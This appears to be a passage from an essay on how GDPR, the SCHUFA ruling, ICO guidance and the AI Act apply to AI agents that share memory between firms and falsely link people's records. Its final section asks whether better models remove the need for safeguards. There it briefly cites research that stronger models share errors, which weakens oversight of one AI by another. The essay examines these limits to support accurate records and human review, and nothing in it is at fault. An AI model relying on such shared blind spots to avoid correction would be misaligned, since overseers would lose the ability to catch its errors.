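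The law also covers machine-generated conclusions. The note that Owen Hughes is high risk is personal data, so the shop must keep it accurate and correct it on request. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO warns that agents can multiply inaccuracies by producing new personal information at scale, but accepts that the required accuracy may vary with the risk of harm. Refusing credit would presumably require a high standard of accuracy.

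EU law also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to agents. If the shop's agent sends the broker a "high risk" label and the broker's agent refuses the son because of it, the shop may have made an automated decision about a sale it had no part in.

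Sharing data between firms creates further duties. The broker needs a purpose compatible with the one for which the shop collected the data. If the data are wrong, the shop must correct them and tell the firms that received them, just as an asylum office must. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (2026) turns the right to correction into nine software requirements, including updating every system that holds the data, keeping a tamper-proof log and notifying third parties. These requirements will be hard to meet if an agent memory can't list who has read an entry.

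The EU's 2019 regulations assign each link to an authority, but the GDPR doesn't. Several suppliers may influence how an agent uses data, so it can be hard to settle which of them is a controller. Firms can deal with part of this in a contract. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms jointly map the data they will exchange and agree in advance how to respond to a leak. Firms could use the same contract to set out who is responsible for a false merge.

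According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act supports the GDPR by dividing responsibilities among those who build and use AI, but it doesn't set out to regulate personal data comprehensively. The Act links to the GDPR's requirement to assess privacy risks before using a system. That requirement works poorly for agents, because a firm may not know in advance which data an agent will use or why. The ICO's examples of bad design include connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need.

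### Whether better models will make the safeguards unnecessary

There is a good case that better models will make fewer of these errors. The language models in the watchlist test made far fewer false matches than the older rule-based program. *DISCERN* got 89% of its answers right with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 61% with a weaker open-weight model. A competing memory system that lacks *DISCERN*'s confirmation rules did about as well overall with the strongest model. A better model might also detect on its own that the son's application has no birth date.

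But a better model can't supply a birth date that nobody gave it. It has to ask the son or look elsewhere, and the shop has to leave the match undecided until the model has an answer. If the shop assistant has entered the father's birth date, even the best possible matcher will make the false link, and with more confidence, just as a perfect fingerprint matcher would link Samia to Rim.

Better models will also handle more records. Suppose a new matcher makes a tenth as many errors per comparison, and two firms each connect four times as many records as before. The number of comparisons rises sixteenfold, so false matches rise by 60%. The share of links that are wrong may still fall if the firms have more customers in common, but more people will have their records linked to someone else's.

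The shop also cannot count on a second model to catch the remaining errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports Kim and colleagues' finding that better models share more errors, and warns that those errors are becoming harder to detect.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this objection, because they varied how much the same model could reason. Without a record of which proposals the user had accepted, more reasoning raised the share of paired tests the model got right from 4% to 7%. With that record, it raised the share from 43% to 73%, so the record helped more when the model could reason more. I expect stronger models to leave fewer cases for people to review, but they will still need a record of which links are unconfirmed.
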